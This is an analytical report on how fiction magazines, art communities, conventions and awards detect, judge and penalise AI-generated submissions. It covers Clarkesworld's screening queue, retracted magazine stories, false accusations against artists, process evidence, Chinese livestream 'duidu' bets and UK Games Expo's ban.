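Clarke was used to a few dishonest submissions, mostly from plagiarists who put their own names on other people's stories and sometimes disguised the text with software. The Guardian's *Sci-fi publisher Clarkesworld halts pitches amid deluge of AI-generated stories* (2023) reported about ten cases in a typical month. The number of bans rose quickly after ChatGPT came out. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023), a reader used Clarke's graph to estimate 50 bans in December 2022, about 115 in January and nearly 350 by mid-February.

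Clarke (2023) reported in *A Concerning Trend* that 38% of Clarkesworld's submissions so far in February had led to bans. On 20 February, the magazine received more than 50 stories before noon, more than human writers normally sent in a whole day. Clarke told Kotaku (2023) that he could either "play whack-a-mole all day" or close submissions and deal with the legitimate ones. He closed submissions, and by then the month's bans had passed 500, according to the news report *Sci-fi magazine Clarkesworld flooded with AI-generated work*.

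Most of the senders seem to have wanted money more than a writing career. Futurism reported that Clarke blamed people on YouTube and TikTok who told viewers they could earn money with ChatGPT. Willison (2023) pointed out that Clarkesworld paid 12 cents a word for stories of up to 22,000 words, so a 5,000-word story would have earned $600. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the senders had "absolutely no hope of selling to us".

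Clarke asked other editors and found that well-known magazines that were always open to submissions suffered most. Promoters of these schemes favoured such magazines because they paid well, and presumably because viewers could submit a story the same day. Asimov's Science Fiction, which received 700 to 750 stories a month, got several called "The Last Hope" from writers with different names, according to The Verge's *AI-generated fiction is flooding literary magazines* (2023). Strange Horizons, which opens for limited periods, saw no big spike before Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions.

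### When a small staff falls behind

Clarke's figures suggest a normal workload of roughly 1,100 stories a month. If 350 bans were 38% of submissions by mid-February, about 570 other stories had arrived in half a month.

Suppose ten slush readers each work five hours a week and spend an average of ten minutes on a story. They can read 300 stories a week, or about 1,300 a month in 217 hours. The staffing is hypothetical, but the first three rows of the table use Clarkesworld's counts of generated stories. The third row assumes that February's bans had continued at the same pace to the end of the month.

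| Generated stories a month | All stories | Hours needed | Stories unread at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (December 2022) | 1,150 | 192 | 0 |
| 115 (January 2023) | 1,215 | 203 | 0 |
| 700 (February 2023) | 1,800 | 300 | 500 |
| 1,100 (half of all submissions) | 2,200 | 367 | 900 |

The team keeps up in January but falls far behind in February. After three months at February's rate, 1,500 stories would be waiting, which is five weeks of work. If *h* is the number of human stories and *R* the number the team can read, the team falls behind once the share of generated stories exceeds 1 − *h*/*R*. In this example, that threshold is about 15%, well below the 38% that Clarke reported.

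The result depends heavily on how easy the generated stories are to recognise. If readers needed only two minutes for each one, the team could just about handle February's submissions. Clarke wrote that the early ones were easy to reject and that he was more worried about how fast their number was growing. If the generated stories improved, each would take longer to read, and the same number could overwhelm a staff that had previously coped.

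### Clarkesworld's separate queue

Clarkesworld reopened to submissions in March 2023 with an automated check that screens stories before the slush readers see them. Clarke, who develops the magazine's submission software, described the system in a May 2025 post. The check sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads. He bans an author only when he is certain that a story is AI-generated or plagiarised. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time.

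When Clarke thinks the software has made a mistake, he moves the story back to the main queue and checks whether the filter needs changing. Clarkesworld has published some of these stories. An author in this position loses a few hours to a couple of weeks, depending on how many generated stories are arriving. The delay doesn't make them miss a place, because the magazine has no monthly limit on acceptances.

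Clarke says his data show no sign that false positives have affected final decisions. But he can count only the false positives he recognises. If he wrongly decides that a person's story is AI-generated, he will record it as a correct rejection.

Clarke has revealed almost nothing about what the software checks, except that it considers earlier flags on an author. He compares it to a spam filter, which stops working well once spammers know how to avoid it, and he has had to adjust his software regularly. In 2023 he also said that disclosing some of the patterns he had noticed, such as regional ones, could make people suspect honest writers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing whether the filter treats some groups of writers unfairly.

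He decided against commercial detectors in 2023 because they flagged human writing as AI-generated, missed text that was AI-generated, and cost more than he thought any short fiction magazine could afford. One detector company was also selling authors a tool to avoid detection.

Clarke describes his own filter as a "pressure valve" and says he did not intend it to save time. For the imaginary team in February, a filter that caught 90% of generated stories and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones would leave the slush readers about 1,150 stories, which they could manage. The editor would have to check about 650 flagged stories alone, which would take more than 100 hours a month at ten minutes each.

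According to Clarke, the screening system has got Clarkesworld through much worse surges than the one that made it close to submissions, but it has added substantially to his workload. He accepts this because he wants unknown writers to be able to submit. A magazine whose editor can't write software, or doesn't have the time, would struggle to do the same.

Generated stories have also become harder to classify. Clarke reports a shift from wholly to partly generated stories, and he is less likely to be certain enough about the partly generated ones to ban the submitter. Submissions averaged 1,233 a month in 2025, about 130 more than in 2024. That count excludes stories that led to bans but includes those that Clarke only suspected of AI assistance or machine translation. The suspected stories, none of which reached the second round, also increased by about 130 a month, so they account for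 all the growth.

### Declarations, windows and limits

Authors who submit to Clarkesworld must declare that they did not create the story "by or with the assistance of" AI tools. They also accept that a false statement may get them banned and end their protection under the magazine's confidentiality policy, which presumably leaves Clarke free to warn other editors. Authors whose stories he buys make a similar promise in their contracts. He had banned thousands of people by May 2025, so the declaration evidently doesn't deter everyone, but it does make a ban easier to justify.

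*Better Without AI* (Klimek, 2026) quotes a rule from Asimov's that forbids authors even to ask ChatGPT for plot or character ideas. The rule is about as broad as a literal reading of the Nebula Award rule, and it relies entirely on authors' honesty.

Uncanny Magazine threatens to stop accepting work from authors who hide their AI use. Its editor, Michael Damian Thomas, wrote in late 2025 that the rule had "little or no effect" on the number of AI stories (Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley*). He considered these stories "fairly obvious" but had not yet blocked anyone, because the magazine doesn't use detectors. Like Clarke, Thomas apparently wants stronger evidence to ban an author than to reject a story.

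Uncanny received 2,800 stories in a submission window of about two weeks that year, or nearly 190 a day, compared with an average of about 41 a day at Clarkesworld. Clarke had predicted in 2023 that limited windows would bring only short-lived relief. Staff can catch up after a window closes, but people can still save up generated stories for the opening day.

Strange Horizons closed its main 2025 window once it had received 1,000 stories. A cap limits the staff's workload, but every generated story takes a place that a human writer could have used. If 38% of the first 1,000 stories were generated, 620 places would be left for human writers. A cap also favours people who are free to submit as soon as the window opens.

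Magazines can also limit how many stories each author submits. Diabolical Plots normally considers one story per author in each submission window. Steffen's *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* reports that the magazine received 1,797 stories, accepted 25 and disqualified seven, but does not say why it disqualified them. The limit discourages mass submission under one name, but a sender can invent more names. Blocking automated senders is also difficult. Duotrope's *Bots and AI* says that the company, which runs submission software for magazines, investigated several suspicious submissions and could not establish that a bot had sent them.

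Some editors have restricted submissions instead. *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily stopped taking online submissions a few months after *Clarkesworld* did, according to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing*, which also describes editors turning to writers they already knew. Inviting known writers avoids most of the reading, but it excludes beginners.

### AI stories that editors published

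In 2026 several magazines concluded that they had published AI-generated stories, and several of the cases involved the same author. *The Archive of Unnamed Joy* (Inskip, 2025) lists at least five names this author used. Inskip pulled the author's story from the fiction podcast Cast of Wonders, and the notice says only that the story did not meet the podcast's requirements.

Solarpunk Magazine's *We Unknowingly Published AI Slop and We're Taking Accountability* explains that the magazine ran two stories under different names in its March 2026 issue without realising that one person had sent both. The editors tried to discuss the stories with the author but got no answer. They removed both stories and sent readers a new version of the issue.

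In *TTL's Statement on AI Generated Stories* (2026), Translunar Travelers Lounge reports that it learned of the allegations on 6 July, five months after publishing a story by the same author. The magazine investigated and found that the author had submitted several times in one reading period under different names. It removed the story and barred the author from submitting again. The repeated submissions broke its rules whether or not AI wrote the story, so the editors did not have to rely only on their judgement of the prose.

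Solarpunk credits several editors in the field with gathering the evidence. An editor who receives one story under one name has little to compare it with, but editors who share information can notice when one person submits under several names. Clarke had already learned of some plagiarists through what he calls a "whisper network". A mistaken suspicion could spread the same way, without the author having a chance to answer it.

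According to Apex Book Company's *AI Statement*, Apex Magazine removed a story from issue 153 on suspicion of AI assistance and offered readers amended copies. It also found one of the author's pen names on the shortlist for a forthcoming anthology. Apex plans to tighten its guidelines and contracts and expand its internal reviews, but it will not use AI detectors or ask authors for notes and drafts.

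Solarpunk and Translunar also refuse to use detectors. Both cite false positives, and Solarpunk thinks it hypocritical to run authors' work through AI while forbidding authors to use it. Without detectors, the magazines depend largely on human readers, and Solarpunk admits that AI writing is getting harder to identify just by reading it.

General literary magazines have had similar trouble. Granta published a regional finalist for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, chosen from 7,806 entries, that the detector Pangram flagged as AI-generated, according to Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026). The flag alone doesn't prove that AI wrote the story. In The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026), published on 3 December, the editors apologised for running work that they were "very confident" was AI-generated, based on an anonymous tip and their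 own analysis. The contributor denied it, and the journal did not name them.

When people ask why he doesn't judge AI stories on their merits, Clarke answers that they are nowhere near good enough and that Clarkesworld has said it doesn't want them. But if the editors at other magazines are right about what they published in 2026, some AI-generated stories are now good enough to be chosen over hundreds of human ones. Clarke's second reason doesn't depend on quality. Clarkesworld doesn't publish mysteries or romances either, and he notes that writers in those genres respect this.

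### The cost to new and international writers

Clarke worried in 2023 that magazines would protect themselves in ways that hurt new and international authors. He expected some to accept work only from writers they knew, to block people who hid their location, or to ban whole regions. A regional ban would have become less effective over time, because the first waves of generated stories came from outside the United States, but by 2025 the United States was the main source.

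Clarkesworld received stories from 133 countries in 2025, and the US share has stayed at around 60% for several years. The filter doesn't appear to have driven foreign writers away, although these totals can't show whether it flags their work more often. The clearest loss is the short submission windows Clarkesworld used to hold for stories in other languages. Clarke calls their results very positive, but the time he spends on AI has "temporarily derailed" them.

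Clarkesworld's rules make this loss worse by also excluding stories that authors have translated with AI. A Brazilian who writes in Portuguese and can't afford a translator has no way to submit. Clarke excludes these stories because an editor who reads only the English version can't easily tell a machine-translated story from a generated one.

Writers who work in English as a second language risk being suspected of using AI because of their style. Translunar says translated stories, stories from non-Western cultures and work by unpublished authors are also at higher risk. The 2026 removals could add to the problem. Cast of Wonders' biography describes the author as Nigerian, and Nigeria is the sixth-largest source of submissions to Clarkesworld. Editors who remember the case may read other Nigerian writers' stories less generously.

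Translunar plans to look at authors' publishing histories, but beginners have none, and the author it barred had a long list of credits. Biographies can also be invented. Camestros Felapton (2026), in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, quotes Clarkesworld's complaint that the journal Daedalus knowingly published an AI-generated story with a generated author biography. The biography mentioned the magazines Clarkesworld, Strange Horizons and The Dark.

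Romie Stott, an editor at Strange Horizons, assumes that writers have followed the guidelines unless there is good reason to think otherwise, and will "live with it" if some cheats get through. This protects beginners from false accusations, and the magazine may lose little more from a mistake than a place in an issue and one of the fifty-dollar payments Stott mentions. The same policy would be riskier at Clarkesworld, which now pays 14 cents a word according to The Grinder, or $700 for a 5,000-word story. Higher pay makes each mistake more expensive and probably attracts more people who are only after the money.

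Trust also doesn't shorten the queue. If a magazine lets generated stories pile up, every author waits longer, and beginners suffer most because they can't rely on invitations. A separate queue like Clarke's seems the better compromise for a large open magazine, since most of its mistakes delay authors by days and a person makes every final decision. Someone still has to be willing to read the suspect stories. In *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, Apex Magazine's editor-in-chief, Lesley Conner, writes that dealing with one published AI story while caring for her grandmother made her question, for the first time in 15 years as an editor, whether the job was worth it.

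## Deciding whether an accused creator used AI

In December 2022, moderators of r/Art, a subreddit with 22 million members, removed a digital painting by the illustrator Ben Moran and banned Moran for posting AI art. Vice's *'I Don't Believe You'* reports that Moran's studio in Vietnam often paints women in warrior-like costumes, in a style that image generators were also producing in large numbers. Moran appealed by private message and offered to send a record of the process or the layered Photoshop file. A moderator replied "I don't believe you," said the design was so obviously AI-prompted that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and advised Moran to "find a different style".

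Moran probably had good evidence. According to Artnet News (2023), the picture was a commissioned book cover. Moran had taken over a colleague's unfinished version and spent about 100 hours on it over a month. The studio normally sends clients a sketch and later stages for approval, so the moderators could have asked for dated images already sent to the client. They would also have needed Moran to explain the file, since another artist had done some of the early work in it.

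PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated* quotes part of the rule, which banned AI along with memes and filters. The moderator said it didn't matter who had painted the picture, which turned a rule about how artists work into one about style. Moran could perhaps use files to prove that a person had made the painting, but not that it didn't look like AI art.

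After Moran published the exchange, a crowd of outsiders descended on the subreddit. The moderators made it private for most of a day and announced that they were ignoring all messages, so anyone else they had banned could not appeal either. A second moderator told Vice that volunteers sometimes have bad days, but that reversing the ban now would let trolls "dictate the state of the community". That reaction is understandable from people under attack, but it meant that Moran remained banned partly because of other people's behaviour, which had no bearing on who painted the picture.

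### Steps in a fair decision

In a fair procedure, the person who suspects a work tells the rule-maker privately which work it is and what looks wrong. The rule-maker puts those points to the creator and looks at the evidence before deciding. Whoever judges the case has no quarrel with either side, gives reasons, and is willing to conclude that the evidence doesn't settle it. Someone else hears the appeal. Moran's case went differently at almost every step. Moran had a chance to answer only after the ban, and the moderators who imposed it also rejected the appeal.

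AO3 permits AI-generated stories, but its procedure for other breaches is a useful model, and volunteers can manage most of it. People who report a story must link to it and explain the problem. AO3 says the number of complaints doesn't affect the result. The volunteers who investigate keep the complainant's name confidential and must step aside if they know anyone involved. If they find a breach, they email the writer an explanation. At least one administrator who took no part in the original investigation considers any appeal, and major decisions need a consensus or a majority vote.

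To use this procedure for AI disputes, AO3 would have to ask creators for evidence before making a decision, because creators have most of it. AO3 generally contacts writers only after deciding that they have broken a rule. That works for an advertisement in a story, which volunteers can see for themselves. Even with the creator's evidence, volunteers might not be able to tell whether the creator used AI. In a 2024 guide that Fansplaining quotes, AO3 said its volunteers could not reliably detect AI and that it would not risk removing legitimate stories.

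An appeal can be much simpler when little is at stake. Substack, the newsletter platform, lets writers report and remove an AI scan of their own work if they think it is wrong, according to 404 Media. Honest writers can quickly remove false results this way, but dishonest writers can also remove correct ones. That may be acceptable for a label, but a ban would be pointless if the people it applied to could remove it as easily.

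### False accusations against Dungeons & Dragons artists

Fans correctly identified the use of AI in a *Dungeons & Dragons* picture of an axe-wielding giant in August 2023, as Fortune reported at the time, but they soon misjudged several other pictures from the game. That December, a YouTuber wrongly accused Nestor Ossandón of using AI for a painting of a dwarf fighter, because of "something feeling off", according to EN World's *WotC Updates D&D's AI Policy After YouTuber's False Accusations*. Many people watched the video before the YouTuber deleted it.

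Wizards of the Coast asked Ossandón, then announced that he had used no generative AI. Ossandón also showed work in progress to the journalist Christian Hoffer and said that only Hoffer and his director had asked him about it. Bell of Lost Souls' *RPG Companies Big and Small Take a Stand Against AI Art* (2023) defended the painting partly because the hands and the bow looked right, which AI pictures often got wrong at the time. Newer generators make that argument useless, and the work in progress would be much better evidence today.

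*Wizards of the Coast Grapples With Growing AI Distrust* describes other complaints from the same week as equally groundless, including some based on the company's job advertisements. In June 2024, fans accused Katerina Ladon of using AI for a picture of a witch and her cat that promoted the new *Player's Handbook*. According to Creative Bloq's *This artist shouldn't have to prove that her Dungeons and Dragons art* (2024), Ladon replied that she painted everything by hand, and she posted her sketches. She admitted the painting was not perfect and blamed a very tight deadline, which can easily lead to the small mistakes that people take for signs of AI.

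Svetlin Velinov's art for the 2024 rulebooks also drew false suspicions of AI use. Rascal's *Dungeons & Dragons' new art direction isn't AI generated but almost worse* describes the new art as generic and dull. That may help explain the accusations, because image generators also produce a lot of polished, generic fantasy art.

These artists had a publisher that had commissioned the work and was prepared to defend them, which few hobbyists have. A publisher's word also becomes less credible when it turns out to be wrong. Weeks after clearing Ossandón, Wizards denied and then admitted that a *Magic* advertisement contained AI art.

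*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and that newcomers are at greater risk because they don't yet have a recognisable style.

Sometimes a creator's denial is true but doesn't settle the matter. Hachette withdrew a horror novel in 2026 after Reddit users questioned where its text came from. Its author, Ballard, denied using AI herself but said an acquaintance she had hired to work on an earlier, self-published version had used it. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) points out that some people will take the withdrawal as confirmation of the accusations, even if the publisher was just unsure. A publisher that can't reach a conclusion could reduce that harm by saying so when it withdraws a book.

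### What each kind of process evidence shows

The finished work often isn't enough to settle a dispute, so accused creators usually offer process evidence, a record of how they made the work. None of the common kinds of evidence is conclusive, and each is easier for some people to produce than for others.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | The creator developed the composition | Someone can trace or generate a sketch after the picture exists | Artists who paint directly or discard sketches |
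| Layered files | The creator built the picture in parts | A person can cut up a generated image or paint over it | Painters on paper or canvas, and artists who merge layers as they work |
| Draft histories | The text grew and changed over time | A writer can retype a chatbot's text and revise it | People who write by hand or don't keep old versions |
| Time-lapse recordings | The picture emerged stroke by stroke | The artist may be copying a generated image off screen, or staging the video | Anyone who didn't record the work at the time |
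| Live work | The creator has the necessary skill now | A skilled artist may still have used AI earlier | People who work slowly or can't perform in front of an audience |

Sharing sketches takes an artist almost no effort if they already exist, as Ladon's did. They are most convincing if a client or art director received them before anyone raised a suspicion, because the artist had no accusation to answer at the time. A layered file contains more detail, but sharing it gives a stranger a working copy of the picture, and the artist may not be free to do that if a client owns the work.

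People who examine a file also need to know how artists work. One participant in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, a study of Chinese art commissions, was suspicious of files in which a highly finished detail had no rough painting underneath. That is a reasonable clue, but the artist might have merged the layers or painted the detail in another program, so the examiner should ask the artist before treating it as proof.

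Most fan fiction writers use pseudonyms, and sharing a draft history with an accuser could reveal who they are. A researcher told Fansplaining that someone might use their full real name in Google Docs but would not attach it to their fan fiction. Some professional writers may be unable to give a publisher the draft history it requests because they followed another publisher's advice. Zeale (2026) quotes the author Gabrielle Perry's claim on social media that Hachette told her not to write her book in Google Docs, because of worries about AI training.

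Time-lapse recordings are popular with artists who expect to be accused. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, had heard from fan artists who now record their drawing and use a more distinctive style. Recording takes little effort once the software is set up, but changing one's style to avoid suspicion is an artistic sacrifice.

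Process evidence may not convince accusers. The comic artist Revoy (2026), in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, collected dozens of comments that accused him of using AI or expressed confusion about it, although he draws every piece by hand and publishes time-lapses. Most commenters have probably never seen the recordings. Process evidence is more useful when a moderator or editor agrees to examine it than when an artist is trying to convince people online in general.

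Some people fake process videos. The Chinese-language article *造假被抓包!中國藝術網紅用 AI 圖假冒自己作品被揭穿* describes an art influencer with more than 300,000 followers who filmed himself painting an enormous picture. Viewers noticed that a Buddha had seven fingers on one hand. A critic compared the video with the finished painting and found that a join between two boards had moved. The critic concluded that the influencer had printed an AI image and added some brushstrokes for the camera, and the influencer later showed his fans how he had used AI to make it. This case is a good reason to check that process evidence is consistent before accepting it.

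Proof videos can also lead people to suspect an honest artist. In the Chinese commission community, people became more suspicious of one artist whose video began with finished line work instead of a rough draft. Another artist's video showed almost no changes during drafting. Both artists may have been hiding something, but an experienced artist drawing a familiar subject may not need many corrections.

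Rule-makers can reduce the unfairness by accepting whatever evidence a creator has. Two or three records that agree, such as a dated sketch, an intermediate file and a message to a client, should count for more than one impressive video. Rule-makers should also ask the creator about the feature that caused concern, because an artist who has no complete record of a picture made two years ago may still be able to explain an odd hand in a minute.

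### Clues that an accuser finds

Accusers sometimes have evidence beyond their impression of the text. The anonymous June 2026 document about Claude's formatting code listed 38 AO3 stories. Fansplaining reports that one story had two instances of the code and another had 402. Neither count could show what Claude had done to the text. One writer said they had used Claude to proofread and format a story, and another said they had used AI in place of a beta reader, a fan who comments on drafts.

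Many fans distinguish between using AI to proofread a story and using it to generate one, so a fair judge would have asked which a writer had done before naming anyone. The document's creators condemned harassment and said they wanted transparency, but they published the list of stories to a large and angry audience. The writer who said they had used Claude for proofreading received death threats and temporarily turned off comments.

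Publishing the method also taught dishonest writers to evade it by pasting their text into another document first. This makes it hard for rule-makers to decide how much to disclose, because an accused writer needs to know the evidence to answer it. Showing the evidence privately to that writer would reveal less than publishing it.

Popular suspicion is much weaker evidence, even when many people seem to share it. Since mid-2025 AO3 has had more automated spam accounts, some of which leave comments accusing writers of using AI. A writer with 20 accusations may therefore have only one human accuser, with the rest coming from spam accounts. AO3 ignores the number of complaints, which is a sensible protection against this.

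Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) argues that admitting AI use and denying it can both fail to protect creators, because people often treat using a chatbot to guide one's thinking as no different from generating the whole work. If a community punishes admitting to AI proofreading as severely as lying about generating a novel, few writers will volunteer the details needed by whoever is judging the case.

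### The AI duidu

Some Chinese artists and their customers settle disputes over AI use with a bet called an AI duidu (对赌). The accused artist draws a new picture on a livestream, and community members vote on whether the artist used AI for the earlier one. *But Can You Draw It Live?* describes the practice through interviews with 17 people from a community that commissions anime-style characters. Eleven had made accusations, five had acted as intermediaries (including two who had also made accusations), and three had been accused.

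In the first livestreams, suspected artists drew in front of an audience to clear their names, with no money involved. According to one intermediary, people started staking money because an artist might otherwise run off, and because a wrongly accused artist deserved compensation. Neither side trusted the other to hold the money, so they began to use an intermediary.

A duidu, or bet, starts with a public suspicion. The accuser may have noticed a braided chain that breaks off, contradictory lighting or a sudden change in style. Sometimes a commission platform has already flagged the picture. Either side can propose the bet, and accused artists do so surprisingly often. If the artist refuses, people may take it as a sign of guilt, although one accuser acknowledged that plenty of artists are socially anxious. An accuser who refuses may look like someone spreading a rumour.

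The two sides then agree on terms. The stake is commonly two to three times what the artist charges for a commission, and each side pays its share to the intermediary. In one case both paid 800 yuan. Some bets require only a public apology. The parties also negotiate the subject of the drawing, the cameras and who may vote. Some put the terms in writing, but others don't, and the rules can change during the livestream or even after the vote. One accused artist thought that finishing a handmade drawing would be enough to win, and found out only after losing that it wasn't.

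The accuser usually chooses a subject that resembles the disputed picture and reveals it after the livestream has started, so that the artist can't prepare an AI image. Sometimes the artist only has to share their screen, but stricter terms require a second camera that films their hands, tablet and desk. Sessions now usually last two hours, partly because earlier ones went on too long, though some have lasted overnight. The audience can range from a few people to thousands.

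Afterwards, voters compare the disputed picture with the live drawing and its intermediate stages. They look for similar technique, such as how the artist handles faces, lines and colours, more than for a similar picture. To vote, artists may need certification from a commission platform, and customers may have to show receipts for past commissions. In the 800-yuan case, 252 of 287 voters decided that the artist had used AI, as did 157 of 202 in another case. The intermediary announces the result and pays the winner.

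### Who wins, and at what cost

The 17 participants reported the outcomes of 20 bets, though some may be the same bet described by two people. Accusers won ten, accused artists won none, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress.

That record can't show how accurate the votes were, because the sample leans heavily towards accusers and nobody has independently established which artists had used AI. One participant also argued that people seldom challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. Artists do occasionally win elsewhere, and another participant put the total at "maybe ten or twenty".

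A cancelled bet can harm an artist nearly as much as a lost one, because people tend to take the artist's withdrawal as indirect confirmation of AI use, whatever the reason for it. In one case the intermediary disappeared with the money, and the accused artist later reported online abuse to the police, who opened an administrative case for insult. Other intermediaries allegedly took bribes or collected evidence for the accuser.

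Drawing live to prove they didn't use AI can be an ordeal for artists. One agreement limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day at work, while mockery in the comments made it hard to concentrate. The same artist had refused to show their hands and room on camera because they found the demand degrading. Some artists avoid correcting lines, an ordinary part of drawing, because viewers might find it suspicious.

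Artists who lose may face blacklisting, public warnings and fewer commissions. The community can do much less for artists who turn out to be innocent. They get the stake, but the accusation may stay online and continue to put off customers. The stake was meant to compensate for this, but it is worth only two or three commissions, which is not much if the damage lasts for years.

Completing a drawing on a livestream doesn't always settle an accusation of AI use. In October 2025, an illustrator known as Shuixing took part in a bet after the social media platform Xiaohongshu flagged a commissioned picture as possibly containing AI. Qian reports in *Prove You're Human* that Shuixing completed a full illustration on a livestream. The accuser remained unconvinced but offered no further evidence, and the dispute faded without a verdict.

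Most participants nevertheless thought the practice did some good. They saw it mainly as a deterrent, since artists who might have to draw in public have more reason not to pass off AI work as their own. They also thought the commission platforms had failed to provide anything better. The duidu only partly meets Ostrom's condition that people should be able to settle conflicts locally and without much burden, because it is local but demands a lot from the accused.

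### Why drawing well live proves little about an earlier picture

A livestream tests whether accused artists can draw something now, but the dispute is about how they made an earlier picture. Passing the test doesn't rule out AI use, because a skilled artist may have used AI to save time and could still draw a similar picture on camera.

Suppose 100 accused artists take the test and 60 of them used AI. Of those 60, 40 aren't skilled enough to draw the disputed picture, and 20 could have drawn it but used AI to save time. The other 40 artists are innocent, but four of them freeze on camera and fail. If voters judge skill perfectly, 56 artists pass, and 20 of those, more than a third, used AI. Of the 44 who fail, four are innocent. If ten innocent artists freeze instead of four, 50 artists fail, and a fifth of them are innocent.

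These numbers are invented, but they show why the test is best at catching people with little skill. One intermediary recalled an artist whose earlier work matched the disputed picture. The artist could clearly have drawn it, but many people still thought AI had retouched it, and a livestream could not settle whether it had.

Moran's painting took two artists about 100 hours, so a two-hour drawing test would have poorly matched how it was made. Artists who revise over several days, take long breaks or consult references may draw much worse than normal in such a test. Someone can also cheat by hiding a reference image off camera or having a better artist take their place.

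Voters can also interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. One accuser said an artist had repeated an unusual mistake from the disputed picture in another picture, and took this to mean that the artist had copied the mistake from an AI image. But artists have habits, so a repeated mistake could equally suggest that the same person drew both pictures. If voters treat both a different technique and a repeated mistake as signs of guilt, the accused artist has little chance of being cleared.

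A live session is most useful when the dispute is about skill. If a customer suspects that a seller can't draw at all, ten minutes of sketching may be enough to settle it, as one accuser suggested. A private video call with a neutral observer both sides accept could provide the same information without the crowd, the bet or the public vote.

### Marks for human-made work

Certification lets a platform check artists before a sale rather than after a dispute. The Chinese commission platform Mihuashi reviews artists and certifies those who pass. One participant in *But Can You Draw It Live?* called this process "the civil-service exam of artists". According to another, platforms typically review a finished image and a limited number of process images. These don't fully show how the artist made even that image.

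Mihuashi certifies artists rather than individual pictures, so its mark is weak evidence about whether a later picture used AI. Participants had seen suspected AI work by certified artists and in the site's featured rankings. Artists who lost a duidu, an informal vote about one picture, sometimes also lost their certification after mass reporting, even though customers rely on that mark for all of an artist's work. AO3 tries to keep this kind of pressure out of its decisions.

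A mark on an individual work is a more direct way to show buyers whether it was made with AI. The Authors Guild's mark for human-authored books and itch.io's "No AI" tag both apply to individual works, though the tag relies only on the creator's answer. It is hard to check how a novel was written because nobody watches the author write it, so any mark for novels has to depend largely on the author's word.

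A recording of the whole process would support a stronger mark. None of the image-tracing systems the duidu researchers reviewed, such as Google's SynthID watermark, uses one. A full recording would be harder to fake than a few sketches, though it might not reveal an AI image on a second screen. Artists would also have to let someone record everything they do, including false starts and private client work, and many are already reluctant to livestream their entire process.

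## Penalties at conventions, contests and awards

Conventions and prize committees have fewer people to monitor than websites do, and they can take more away from those who break the rules. Dragon Con, a popular culture convention in Atlanta, attracts more than 70,000 visitors but only hundreds of vendors, according to Plagiarism Today's *The AI Wars Come to DragonCon* (2025). Each vendor signs a contract and works at a table that staff can visit. If the organisers close the stand, sales stop at once, and the vendor can't return an hour later under a new name, as a banned spammer can on a website.

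Floor space is also limited, so every stand that sells AI-generated work takes a place from somebody else. These stands can hurt nearby sellers too. Aaron and Shannon Long, artists quoted by Deseret News (2025), spent a weekend opposite a booth that sold AI-generated dragon prints at very low prices. They had to cut their prices heavily and barely hoped to earn back the booth fee.

The drawback is that organisers make their mistakes in public. A magazine editor can reject a suspect story privately, but when a convention closes a stand, customers and rivals see it, and some take photographs. A prize committee has usually announced its finalists or winners before anyone objects, so a disqualification becomes news.

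### UK Games Expo

UK Games Expo faced pressure over AI for almost a year before it wrote a rule for its main halls. In November 2025 it drew a backlash for a paid promotion of *Gates of Krystalia*, a role-playing game whose publisher used AI for some of its art. Wargamer's *Tabletop creators push back against AI at UK Games Expo 2026* (2026) reports that the exhibitor terms at the time banned weapons and anything likely to cause offence, but did not mention AI.

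The game designer Kat Southern told Wargamer that many stalls at UK Games Expo (29 to 31 May 2026) seemed to be using AI, but Southern could confirm only two cases. Adventure Bears had used it for a banner and advertising, and Map Map Games had used it for *Blocks of Glory*. No rule required exhibitors to post a notice about AI, and Chan writes that both companies exhibited without disclosing their use of it. Southern, however, described Map Map Games as very open about its methods. Both accounts could be right if the company discussed AI elsewhere but put no notice on its stand.

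Some exhibitors made their own labels. Steph Windross, a designer who runs a small printing business, produced red "Human Made" signs for any stall that wanted one, and the publisher Rowan, Rook & Decard offered to help pay for them. Windross thought a boycott would fail because the organisers would give the space to another vendor, possibly one who used AI. The signs let exhibitors show customers and organisers how they felt while keeping their stands. Windross still worried about ending up on a blacklist.

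UK Games Expo published its AI policy around 24 September. It had already barred AI work from the Bastion, its market for very small publishers, according to *UK Games Expo bans generative AI art and text* (Girdwood, 2026). The new rule extended the ban to all the trade halls.

At UK Games Expo, exhibitors risk closure and a ban from future shows only if they refuse to remove an item. Girdwood describes the ban as permanent, but the event's *AI Policy* doesn't specify its length.

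Asking for removal first is lenient, because an exhibitor who complies loses only the sales of one product. This helps exhibitors who made an honest mistake, but it also lets dishonest ones sell an AI-generated game until somebody notices and then remove it.

Chan asked the organisers how they would identify AI-generated work and got no immediate answer. If the organisers ask exhibitors for proof, small teams will have the most trouble finding time to gather it. Girdwood reports that independent publishers had already complained at convention panels about having to keep drafts, layered files and work logs.

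loicchezgusco (2026), in *UK Games Expo bannit l’IA*, criticises the policy for having no definition of AI work, no means of detection and no appeal. The first criticism is a little harsh, because the policy does set a threshold and exempt some tools, however vaguely. The lack of an appeal seems more serious. The organisers have absolute discretion, and an exhibitor who wins an argument with them after the weekend has still missed the show.

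The organisers broke their own ban before they could apply it to anyone else in the main halls. In October they posted a graphic on social media to promote an exhibitor, Killer Board Games, and artists noticed signs of AI. *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post* (Girdwood, 2026) quotes the organisers' explanation that a member of the content team had built the picture from several images, layers and filters, one of which contained an "AI assistance tool". The designer had not meant to use AI. The organisers apologised and promised to avoid that function in future.

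The graphic might not have broken the rule for exhibitors, which allows minor editing. The organisers did not say how much the filter had changed. By treating any AI assistance as a breach, they held themselves to a stricter standard than their written rule, and exhibitors may now wonder which standard will apply to them.

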